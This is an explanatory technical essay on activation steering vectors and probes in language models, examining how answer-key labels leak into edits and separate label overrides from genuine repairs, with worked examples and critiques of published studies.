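# Gold labels in steering vectors and probes, and what makes a correction deployable

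## What an activation edit is and where gold labels enter it

An activation edit changes the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text, without changing the model's trained weights. Researchers have used such edits to make a model refuse requests, switch the language of its replies, and correct its wrong answers. An edit meant to correct answers usually needs a set of questions with gold labels, which are the answers that an evaluation's answer key counts as correct. Researchers also use gold labels to measure whether the edit worked. Because the labels are used for both purposes, information from the answer key can pass through the edit into the model's output, and the resulting higher score can be mistaken for a correction.

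### Activations, layers and output scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier positions in the text and adds its result to the vector. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model used in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

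After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit of a token w as a product of two vectors:

logit(w) = x · U_w

Here x is the last layer's activation and U_w is a fixed list of numbers for token w. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model picks its next token. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", the answer depends only on which of the two logits is larger.

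### The edit and two ways to build its vector

The standard edit is an addition:

h' = h + αv

The activation h is what the model computed at a chosen layer and position. The steering vector v is fixed in advance and multiplied by a number α, the strength. The model then continues its computation from h' = h + αv instead of h. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) puts several published methods into this form and shows that they differ mainly in how they obtain v. In a typical set-up, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds αv at layer 40, at every token position, and runs the same prompts with α = 0 as a control.

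Since v is fixed, it does not depend on the question. If the edit is made at the last layer, substituting h' into the formula for the logits shows that each logit changes by α(v · U_w), whatever the input. (Most current models rescale the activation just before the output step, so in practice the shift is only roughly constant.) Such an edit can favour "no" over "yes", but it cannot limit this to the questions where "no" is right. An edit in an earlier layer may affect different inputs differently, because the later layers process the sum non-linearly. Whether those differences are useful has to be tested.

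One common way to get v is to take a difference of means, which is the average activation on one group of examples minus the average on another. Braun used questions such as whether the model would prefer ten dollars now or a hundred in a week. Braun ran each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer attached and once with the letter of the patient one. Averaging the difference between the two activations over 250 questions gave a vector for impatience. *COMPASS* (2026) uses the same method for correctness. The researchers ran the model once on every question, graded its answers against the key, and subtracted the mean activation on wrongly answered questions from the mean on correctly answered ones.

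Im and Li prove that for paired examples this choice minimises the average squared distance that remains after the shift. If h₊ and h₋ are the two activations of a pair, the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² is smallest when v is the mean of h₊ − h₋, because a mean minimises squared error. However, a vector that is best on average may fit no single item well.

The other common way goes through a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property such as correctness from activations. A logistic probe computes

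P(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the gold labels as closely as possible. The weight vector w then serves as v. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, build both kinds of vector for a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. The labels sort the activations into two groups in one construction and supply the targets for training in the other.

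The difference of means and the weights of the best linear classifier can point in different directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and within each group both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. On average, the correct group is 1 higher than the incorrect group on the first number and equal to it on the second. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because the second number, useless by itself, helps to cancel noise in the first. Those weights are sensible for classifying activations, but using them as an edit also lowers the second number, on which the groups don't differ on average. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, make the general argument, which *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) had also sketched. They report that difference-of-means directions classify true and false statements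 about as well as logistic probes and have more influence on the model's output.

An edit can change a model's output without correcting it. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced Marks and Tegmark's experiment on a LLaMA-2 model. Adding the truth direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's TRUE-versus-FALSE scores for true and false statements, compared with 85% in the original. The effect is strong and replicates, but it makes the model lean towards calling false statements true.

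### The four entry points

Gold labels can enter an edit through its direction, its settings, its trigger, or a state copied in at run time.

Gold labels enter the edit most visibly through its direction, v. In *COMPASS*, the answer key determines which activations count as correct and which as incorrect, so the labels shape v. Any other difference between the two groups also shapes it. *COMPASS* reports that correct answers mostly began with the token "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, and a difference of means necessarily includes that contrast.

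The settings are the layer, the strength and the token position. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), which steers a model towards German or away from refusal, chose layers and positions after checking the success rates of several combinations. When success means agreement with an answer key, such a search uses gold labels even if v was built without them. Im and Li tried six strengths on a validation set and reported results on separate test questions, so the test labels did not affect the choice of strength. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared clean and careless procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets. Picking a model configuration by its test score inflated AUC, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0.5 for chance to 1, by 0.040 on average. Careless rescaling of the data, a fault that textbooks stress, changed AUC by at most 0.005. These were ordinary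 classifiers on tables, so the effect sizes may not carry over to steering, but the same mechanism applies.

A trigger determines which inputs the edit applies to, and it is useful because steering every input does damage. Im and Li found that the difference-of-means vector lowered the average probability of the answer counted as correct on test questions where the unsteered model already favoured it. The drop occurred for all seven behaviours they tested and ranged from 7 to 53 percentage points. The simplest remedy is to edit only the items the model gets wrong, but finding them requires the answer key. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) instead trains a classifier on early activations to predict failure, and applies the edit only when the classifier predicts one. The classifier needs labels during training but not when it runs on a new question.

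The last place gold labels can enter is activation patching, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as a standard tool for finding the components behind a behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one input, the donor, records an activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes another input. In the edit equation, αv becomes h_donor − h, a different vector for every item. If the researcher picks the donor because it leads to the right answer for the item being corrected, the edit depends on that item's gold label.

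### When fitting on labels becomes leakage

Fitting v, α or a trigger on labelled examples is ordinary supervised learning, like training a spam filter on messages that people have sorted. *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, defines leakage as introducing information about the target that should not legitimately be available. For an activation edit, that information is the gold labels of the items on which the researchers report the result.

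An edit depends on an evaluated item's gold label if changing that label in the key and rebuilding the edit by the same procedure could change what the edit does to that item. A vector fitted on other questions does not depend on the label. A strength chosen by the score on the evaluated set depends on it at least slightly, and a trigger that fires on wrong answers depends on it completely.

When labels leak through the direction or the settings, researchers can fix the problem by building and tuning the edit on some items and holding out the labels of others for the final measurement. Braun keeps training and test prompts strictly apart for this reason. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, also count dependence between training and test samples as leakage, and a test question that merely rewords a training question seems to qualify.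 Splitting the data doesn't help an oracle edit, which needs information about the correct answer, or about whether the model is wrong, on the item being edited. Unlike a deployable edit, it can't run on a question whose answer nobody has supplied.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers "yes" to all 100 questions on a test where the correct answer is "yes" for 60 and "no" for 40, so it scores 60%. A researcher then adds a constant vector that raises the logit of "no" enough to flip every answer. Besides accuracy, the outcome can be described by the repair rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the edit makes right, and the harm rate, which is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

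| Where the push applies | Accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only on items the model gets wrong | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| On a random half of each group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everywhere | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The vector is the same in every row, so it contains no information about any particular question. It is a pure label override, an edit that pushes the output towards one answer label whatever the input. The perfect score comes from the trigger. Because the model always answers "yes", it is wrong exactly when the answer is "no", so a list of the items on which the trigger fires is a copy of the answer key. More generally, if a trigger fires on a share t of the items the model gets wrong and a share f of those it gets right, accuracy after the edit is 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4t. The edit raises accuracy only when t is greater than 1.5f, so a trigger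 unrelated to correctness can never beat the original 60%.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found nearly this situation in a small Llama model that never recognised contradictions. The same thing happens without an activation edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined a method in which a model revises its own answers and the gold label determines when it stops. With the label, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of revision.

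Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the most when there are only two options, because the other must be right. With K options, a model that discards its first answer and guesses at random among the rest corrects 1/(K − 1) of its errors on average. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models only whether their answers to four-option mathematics questions were right or wrong. Random guessing would correct 33.3% of the errors; GPT-4o corrected 33.4% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. All five models scored higher than when they reflected without this feedback, partly because it kept them from changing correct answers.

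### Three claims that a higher score can suggest

"The edit fixed the model's errors" can mean that the score rose on this set of items, that the edit would help on new inputs, or that the failing computation now works. In the yes/no example, only the first is true.

A claim about new inputs requires a deployable edit and held-out labels, and it covers only inputs that resemble those in the test. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector that was built to favour correct answers and applied unchanged to questions from two benchmarks. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, whether that answer was correct or wrong. It would therefore appear to improve accuracy on a test set where the model mostly gives the correct answer more probability.

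An edit can also help on new inputs without repairing anything. In a variant of the example, the "yes" logit leads by 3 on the yes-items and by only 1 on the no-items, so the model still answers "yes" every time. A constant push of 2 towards "no" on every input then gives 100% accuracy, including on new questions with the same pattern. A researcher could find that value legitimately on training items, and the edit would be useful and deployable, but it only moves a threshold. The size of the lead already separated the two kinds of question, and the edit doesn't change the computation that produces it.

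Showing that an edit is a repair therefore requires evidence of what it does inside the model and to answers that were already right. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) check separately whether an edit moves a decision away from the wrong option, whether the decision reaches the right one, and whether correct decisions survive. Knowing where an error arises is also not enough to show that an edit there will repair it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traces sign errors in mathematics to the layers that write the plus or minus sign. Subtracting the sign direction there moved the answers of four models but had almost no effect on a fifth, Phi. In those four models, it moved correct answers as well as errors, though by less, and the researchers found no direction in the space they examined that separates a correct minus sign from a wrong one.

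## When successes and failures differ by class, the vector carries the class label

A model's right and wrong answers often differ in more than correctness. In *COMPASS*, for example, they also differed in their first tokens. If a model does well on questions whose answer is "yes" and badly on questions whose answer is "no", subtracting its failures from its successes mostly subtracts no-questions from yes-questions. The resulting vector contains the difference between the two kinds of question, and possibly little else.

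### How the class enters the vector

Suppose the activation on an item is the sum of a baseline m, a part u that appears when the item belongs to class C, a part r that appears when the model answers correctly, and noise that averages to zero. The mean over successes is m + P(C | success)u + r, and the mean over failures is m + P(C | failure)u. Subtracting gives

v = [P(C | success) − P(C | failure)]u + r

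If C makes up 20% of the successes and 70% of the failures, then v = r − 0.5u. If C is equally common in both groups, the u term cancels and v = r.

Now suppose every success falls outside C and every failure falls inside it. The vector is then r − u, and we can measure only two averages from the activations, m + r and m + u. Adding any vector d to both r and u, and subtracting it from m, leaves both averages unchanged, so more data of the same kind can't show how much of the vector reflects correctness. We also can't weight the classes equally, because C has no successes.

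A task with two possible answers has a further complication. The model's own answer also affects the activation, especially in late layers, and within one class a right answer and a wrong one are always different words. Let g, o and r stand for the contributions of the gold label, the model's answer and correctness, each added or subtracted according to the case:

| Gold label | Model's answer | Mean activation |
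|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | m + g + o + r |
| contradiction | contradiction | m − g − o + r |
| contradiction | entailment | m − g + o − r |
| entailment | contradiction | m + g − o − r |

A model that always answers "entailment" produces only two cases, m + g + o + r when it is right and m − g + o − r when it is wrong, and their difference is 2g + 2r. Comparing right and wrong answers on contradiction items alone removes g but gives 2r − 2o, which mixes correctness with a push towards answering "contradiction". Isolating r requires examples of all four combinations of gold label and answer, so that the average of the two wrong cases can be subtracted from the average of the two right ones.

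Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used a similar decomposition to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They modelled each activation as a topic average plus two truth directions, a general one that always points from false to true and one that reverses for statements containing "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two, but negated statements need the difference. When they fitted both directions on affirmative and negated statements, the general direction ranked a true statement above a false one about 98% of the time. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the balance between the two depends on depth. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%, but by the middle layers the general direction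 explained more. Both results concern classifying statements, so they don't show that adding the general direction would correct anything.

Balancing by gold label also does not control for which answer the model initially prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* describes two correct-minus-wrong vectors, each averaged over 80 pairs of answers. One vector came from questions where the model gave the correct answer more probability, and the other from questions where it preferred the wrong answer. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, although the labels meant the same thing in both.

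### A model that never answers "contradiction"

Yuan and Vlachos studied a case where the confound is almost total. Their benchmark gives a model a premise and a hypothesis, and the model reasons step by step before it outputs "entailment" or "contradiction". For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct got 99.7% of 11,427 entailments right and none of 4,957 contradictions, for an overall accuracy of 69.6%. Those rates imply about 31 wrong answers on entailments, so contradictions made up 99.4% of its failures and none of its successes. The coefficient of u is therefore −0.994.

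Some of those gold labels are doubtful. The benchmark counts "A is next to C" as a contradiction of "A is next to B" and "B is next to C", but all three statements are true of three people at a round table. This rule family supplies 2,088 of the 4,957 contradictions, and the benchmark has no neutral label for it. The one-sided failure is also less widespread than the headline suggests. In a larger run, 12 of 18 models recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions, but five of those 12 also got fewer than 10% of entailments right, which leaves seven with the one-sided failure.

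Yuan and Vlachos scaled a success-minus-failure vector to length 1.5 and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the rule families that the model failed, it corrected 100% of the contradictions and harmed no other answer. They got the same result with Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models, though they tested Gemma on only 256 items. Every item in those rule families has the gold label "contradiction", so knowing that an item belongs to one of them reveals the answer. Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge this and treat the result as a best case that no one could deploy.

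Their test of whether such an edit is more than a label override is Cross-Rule Transfer, which has four steps:

1. Find rule families on which the unedited model scores at least 95%.
2. Apply the vector to every item in those families, with no trigger.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, count how many new errors are the target label, and test the change for statistical significance.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, call the edit a repair of reasoning. If it falls and the target label dominates the errors, call the edit a label override.

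This check can reveal a constant push towards "contradiction" because the two sets of rules share their answer words. The usual check for side effects, such as an unrelated trivia test, would not reveal it because the model never has to choose between "entailment" and "contradiction".

On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model mislabeled all 298 missed items as contradictions. Five random samples gave nearly the same figure. A vector built from the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, reduced accuracy to 44.2%. Vectors built from failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, reduced accuracy on items the model had handled well from at least 95% to 35.4%. The researchers give no sample size for that check.

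Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because the push of 2 towards "no" in the earlier yes/no variant would pass without repairing anything. A model can also meet the entry condition without being able to follow the rules, since one that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on entailment rules. The fall to 40.4% therefore measures harm to right answers but doesn't show that the model could follow the rules in the first place.

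### Controls on where and how the vector acts

The best evidence that the vector overrides the label comes from varying where it is added. Adding it only at the final label token corrected all the contradictions, while adding it only as the model wrote out its reasoning corrected none. If the vector improved the reasoning, adding it during the reasoning should have had some effect.

The early-layer control is less persuasive. Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% but made 3,465 right answers wrong, and Yuan and Vlachos interpret this effect as weak and unspecific. But the late-layer vector avoided side effects only because of its trigger. Without it, the vector lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.3%. The side effects at layer 2 suggest that run had no trigger either. If so, steering at layer 2 did better than late-layer steering when neither used a trigger.

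To test transfer between models, the researchers fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's on 1,000 pairs and used it to transfer the vector. Accuracy on the target items rose from 6.2% to 96.6%. A map fitted on Wikipedia text gave 95.2%, and a random map left accuracy at 6.2%. These results could be explained by the two models having either a similar direction for the output label or a similar internal representation of contradiction.

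As a further control, the researchers shuffled the success and failure labels before averaging, and the resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". They attribute this to the confound, which they say keeps even a shuffled vector aligned with the label direction. This seems wrong as stated, because shuffling gives both groups the same expected mix of classes, so the expected difference between their averages is zero. Some random difference remains, and scaling it up to full strength could produce a label vector if the activations vary mostly along the label axis. But its sign would be random, so a single successful shuffle is weak evidence for their explanation. Random vectors of the same length changed no answers, which rules out a generic disturbance as the cause.

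### Results that do not fit together

The paper contradicts itself on strength, and the outcome matters for its main conclusion. The text says that strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to restore contradictions, that strengths from 1.0 override everything, and that nothing in between works. The table of results for the vector without a trigger shows something else:

| Strength | Accuracy on the main benchmark | Accuracy on CLUTRR (family relationships) |
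|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3% | 50% |

The 100% scores seem to cover both classes, although an appendix describes them as recovery on contradiction items. They start from a baseline of 69.6%, which is the unedited model's accuracy on both classes together. On contradictions alone, the baseline would be 0%, because the unedited model gets every contradiction on the main benchmark wrong. If the table is correct, a moderate push with no trigger fixes every error without causing new ones.

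As in the yes/no variant, a constant push could do that if the lead for "entailment" were always smaller on contradictions than on entailments. The collapse result partly supports this. At strength 1.5 the vector flips every contradiction item but leaves 40.4% of the entailments unchanged, so the leads must be distributed differently in the two classes. Averaged over the classes, accuracy rises from 49.9% to 70.2%, whereas flipping every answer would leave it at about 50%. The model's scores apparently contain some information about the right answer that its fixed preference for "entailment" hides. Separate recall figures for the two classes at each strength would settle this.

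The size of the collapse is also uncertain. An accuracy of 68.3% on 16,384 items means about 11,190 correct answers, of which at most 4,957 can be contradictions. At least 54.5% of the entailments must then still have been answered correctly, compared with 40.4% in the sample of 500. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of that size.

The sign of the vector is a separate problem, because the main text and an appendix describe constructions that point in opposite directions. According to the main text, the successes are almost all entailments and the failures almost all contradictions, so the vector is approximately the entailment mean minus the contradiction mean. Adding it should push a model towards "entailment", which Llama already answered every time. In the appendix, the vector is instead 100 contradiction items that the model got right with the help of worked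 examples in the prompt, minus 100 that it got wrong (the 2r − 2o case above). This vector points towards "contradiction", which matches the observed behaviour, so it is probably the one the researchers used. If so, it contains the answer the model was about to give, and perhaps traces of the different prompts, rather than the class of the question.

The evidence from other models is thin. Qwen scored 45.2% on the entailment rules, far below the 95% the test requires, and the paper presents the Qwen result only as a directional comparison. Steering raised Qwen's score to 74.2% by reducing its false contradictions from 270 to 129. Gemma met the requirement with 98.9%, but the paper reports no transfer test for it. The grading script couldn't read most of DeepSeek's unedited output. Steering raised DeepSeek's accuracy on three other tasks to between 94% and 100%, which Yuan and Vlachos attribute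 to a forced label that happened to match the key. But a single forced label can't score 100% on CLUTRR, where they describe the classes as balanced and the steered answers as mixed.

Even if these conflicts stay unresolved, the result supports a narrow conclusion about one small model at strength 1.5. The perfect score came from a trigger that contained the answer. The vector worked by changing the final label, and even by the more lenient count, it turned more than 40% of the right answers on related rules into wrong ones. The results don't establish that every strength fails, that the model has no usable information about contradictions, or that a vector from better-matched groups would do the same.

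### Comparing the vector with a constant logit bias

If a vector only favours one label, adding a constant to that label's logit should work equally well. Yuan and Vlachos tried this with a constant of 3, tuned to match the shift their vector caused. Both methods scored 100% on the main benchmark with the trigger and 68.3% without it. Their scores also matched on three other tasks of 100 items each, at 50%, 29% and 46%. The matches on those three tasks are weak evidence, because Llama answered "entailment" to every item before the edit and "contradiction" to every item afterwards, and any two edits that flip every answer this way will get the same score. The match on the main benchmark is stronger evidence because some answers there did not change, although equal totals don't prove that both methods changed the same items.

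Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, provide an independent test. They asked when models judge that an action, such as calling a tool, is warranted, and they separated two quantities from signal-detection theory. Let H be the share of warranted actions that a model accepts and F the share of unwarranted ones. With z converting a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve,

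sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case, and the criterion measures how strongly it is biased against acting. A model with H = 50% and F = 16% has a sensitivity of about 1 and a criterion of 0.5. Pushing the model towards acting by the same amount in every case could raise H to 84% and F to 50%. Sensitivity would still be about 1 and the criterion would be −0.5, but accuracy on a balanced test would be 67% in both cases.

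The researchers trained a probe on the models' own yes/no answers, without gold labels, and used its weights as the steering vector. In Mistral-Small-24B, the vector raised how often the model called a tool from 37% to 55%, moved the criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Sensitivity stayed stable partly because the researchers considered only strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value. When they used 50 labelled examples per benchmark to choose the direction and size of the adjustment, a constant bias on the answer token did as well as steering in 19 of 20 model-benchmark combinations.

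Dong and colleagues also found an effect that a preference for "Yes" doesn't fully explain. They trained some copies of two models to imitate the steered version and others to imitate a version with a raised "Yes" logit. On two benchmarks whose answers are not yes or no, the copies that imitated the steered version became more ready to act than the others. In Qwen3-8B, the raised logit accounted for half to three quarters of the shift. The models became no better at telling warranted actions from unwarranted ones, so the remainder isn't a repair either. Ordinary training on the gold labels did improve that ability and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on held-out questions from the same benchmark, but the gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

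Adding a constant to each answer option's score can be a legitimate fix when the model's fault is a bias toward certain options. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) takes about 100 held-out questions with equal numbers of each gold label, computes the average log-probability of each answer option, and subtracts those averages from the options' log-probabilities on new questions. On bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four-option knowledge questions, where the model had little bias, it had almost no effect. The correction is deployable, but it often transfers poorly. It kept at least 80% of its benefit in 22% of cases when reused on another dataset, and in 10% when reused on another model.

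Removing a bias also doesn't guarantee right answers. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports 298 conditions in which models nearly always gave the same label. Measuring each item's score against its batch average, which requires no gold labels, restored a balanced mix of answers in all 298 conditions but restored accuracy in only 207. In the other 91, the models gave both answers but too often matched them to the wrong questions. A steering vector for a one-sided failure should therefore have to outperform a tuned constant bias, not just the unedited model.

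### Removing the class label from the vector

Yuan and Vlachos name three ways to keep the class label out of a vector: balancing the groups by class, projecting out the output directions, and swapping the labels in the prompts. They don't test any of these, but other work is relevant to each.

Balancing works when the data allow it. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples that were about 90% one topic. With the skewed data, mean-based vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. Their method, which suppresses directions that the other concepts share, reached 0.543 without topic labels. The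 topic was incidental in that study, and examples of each concept existed outside the dominant topic. Llama's contradictions are harder to balance because the successes are missing. If the appendix describes the real vector, Yuan and Vlachos had balanced the gold labels by using only contradiction items, so the successes and failures differed in the model's answer instead of the class. Worked examples in the prompt might produce all four combinations, provided that every group gets the same kind of prompt.

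Projection removes the component of v that lies along the difference between the two labels' output directions. Even a small component can matter a great deal. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) takes vectors that switch a model from one tool to another and splits each into a part along the output direction of the new tool's first token and a remainder. The output part made up only 7% to 17% of the vector's length, yet at the last layer the remainder alone was much less effective than the whole vector. Yuan and Vlachos describe their own vector's alignment with the label direction as "high" but leave measuring it to future work.

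Projection may not remove the label bias when it is applied earlier in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that the average shift just before the output is similar for vectors added at most layers. Later layers could therefore turn a cleaned vector back into a label bias. Some vectors contain more than a preference for fixed words, so projection would not necessarily remove everything in them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes vectors for tasks such as naming a country's capital, which mostly promote likely answers to the particular question. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports vectors that make a model reconsider its reasoning although they don't point towards words such as "wait". Vectors from later layers did point towards those words but steered less well. It is unclear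 whether anything useful would remain of a correctness vector after projection. When r itself lies partly along the label direction, projection removes that part as well.

Swapping the labels means giving each answer word opposite meanings in different prompts, so that a preference for the word cancels out. Replacing the words is not enough, since Llama still recognised no contradictions when Yuan and Vlachos tried "Yes"/"No" and "A"/"B". Dong and colleagues swapped the meanings by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant act. Comparing the two wordings let them estimate the preference for a word separately from the reluctance to act. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "No". The other 12 were still reluctant after that preference was subtracted. When the researchers applied the reversal to the models they had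 trained to imitate steering, most of the shift changed sign, which means that the training had mainly taught a preference for "Yes". A correctness vector averaged over both wordings would lose the preference for a word but keep any tendency to judge every hypothesis as entailed, because a model with that tendency gets every contradiction wrong under either wording.

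## Vectors that follow answer letters instead of judgements

Even after a researcher balances the classes, the answer key can affect a vector through the prompt format. Many tests are multiple choice and store each gold label as a letter. If a task always lists "expected behaviour" as option C, a vector built from its items could push a model towards judging behaviour as expected, towards writing "C", or both. The confound that Yuan and Vlachos studied arises because a model fails mostly on one class, whereas this one comes from the prompt and would exist even if the model made no errors.

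The problem is worst in classification tasks, where each letter always has the same meaning. In a quiz where the correct letter varies at random, a constant push towards C usually doesn't help.

### How a letter gets into the vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, a common method for building vectors from multiple-choice questions, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Braun used it to build the impatience vector. The two prompts in each pair are the same question with "A" or "B" attached, so they differ only in the answer letter. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, the points always separated by letter. From about a third of the way through the layers, they also separated by behaviour.

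If B always marks the behaviour, the average also contains the difference between "B" and "A". That difference cancels if each letter marks the behaviour in half of the pairs, just as a class's contribution cancels when the class is equally common among successes and failures.

For this reason, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, assigned the letters at random. Across 40 datasets, how strongly a vector steered the model still often depended on the target answer's letter. The favoured letter also varied, from B in a dataset about accepting changes to the model to A in one about the model's self-awareness. Balancing the letters while building a vector therefore doesn't make its effect independent of the letters in a new prompt.

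Activations just before the answer are especially likely to carry the letter, because models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter later. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on two models to predict which of four options the model would pick, then reassigned the letters without retraining the probes. Just after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, the reverse was true of probes in the late layers. Models copy information between positions using attention heads. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports that only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contribute noticeably to any answer letter, and that some of those heads favour particular letters.

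In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in 60 medical triage cases. Probes on the activations from the case description predicted whether the patient needed emergency care with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. The same information was harder to read at the last token before the answer. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and found that the medical features they had identified were inactive at that token. In two Gemma models, features most active on the multiple-choice instructions made up over 91% of the total contribution to the letter logits. That total counts contributions whether they raise or lower a logit, so it doesn't show which features decided the answer. Still, the result suggests that a vector taken from the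 last token before the answer will contain a lot of information about the answer format.

### Freezing the vector and reassigning the letters

Held-out items can't reveal the problem if they use the same format, however many there are. When C means "expected" in every prompt, the probability of C is also the probability of "expected". A vector that only promotes C will therefore get the same score as one that changes the judgement.

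In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) test whether a vector follows the answer letter or the judgement. They keep the vector fixed and change what the letters mean, a procedure they call Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. Their main dataset is NormBank, which labels a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

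The researchers paired contexts that share a setting and a behaviour but have different gold labels. For each of four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), they built three vectors: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. Each vector is the mean activation for the target label minus the mean for the source label, computed from up to 2,048 pairs. They took the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer letter. While they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

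The researchers fixed the layer at about three quarters of the model's depth and the strength at 0.8 before testing any other assignment. They kept all contexts with the same setting and behaviour in one split, so a test item could not be a variant of a training item. They tested each vector on up to 512 pairs and subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length.

Let Δs(X) be the change that steering causes in the log-likelihood of letter X. The two quantities are:

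letter-following effect = Δs(target's original letter) − Δs(source's original letter)

meaning-following effect = Δs(target's current letter) − Δs(source's current letter)

Gao and colleagues call them the extraction-index effect and the semantic-label effect. Under the original assignment they are identical.

Take the vector from taboo to expected, and reassign the letters so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal. The letter-following effect is still Δs(C) − Δs(A), but the meaning-following effect is now Δs(A) − Δs(B). Two invented vectors, each of which raises one letter by 2 and lowers another by 2, give opposite results:

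| Invented vector | Δs(A) | Δs(B) | Δs(C) | Letter-following | Meaning-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes from letter A to letter C | −2 | 0 | +2 | 4 | −2 |
| Pushes from "taboo" to "expected" | +2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

The real vectors behaved much more like the first row. Averaged over the four models and three vectors, the results were:

| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter-following | Meaning-following |
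|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal (cyclic) | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo (cyclic) | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected (swap) | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal (swap) | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo (swap) | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target over the source by about 100. Under the second cyclic assignment, the same vectors cut the odds of the target meaning to about 38% of their earlier value and raised the odds of the letter previously assigned to it about twentyfold.

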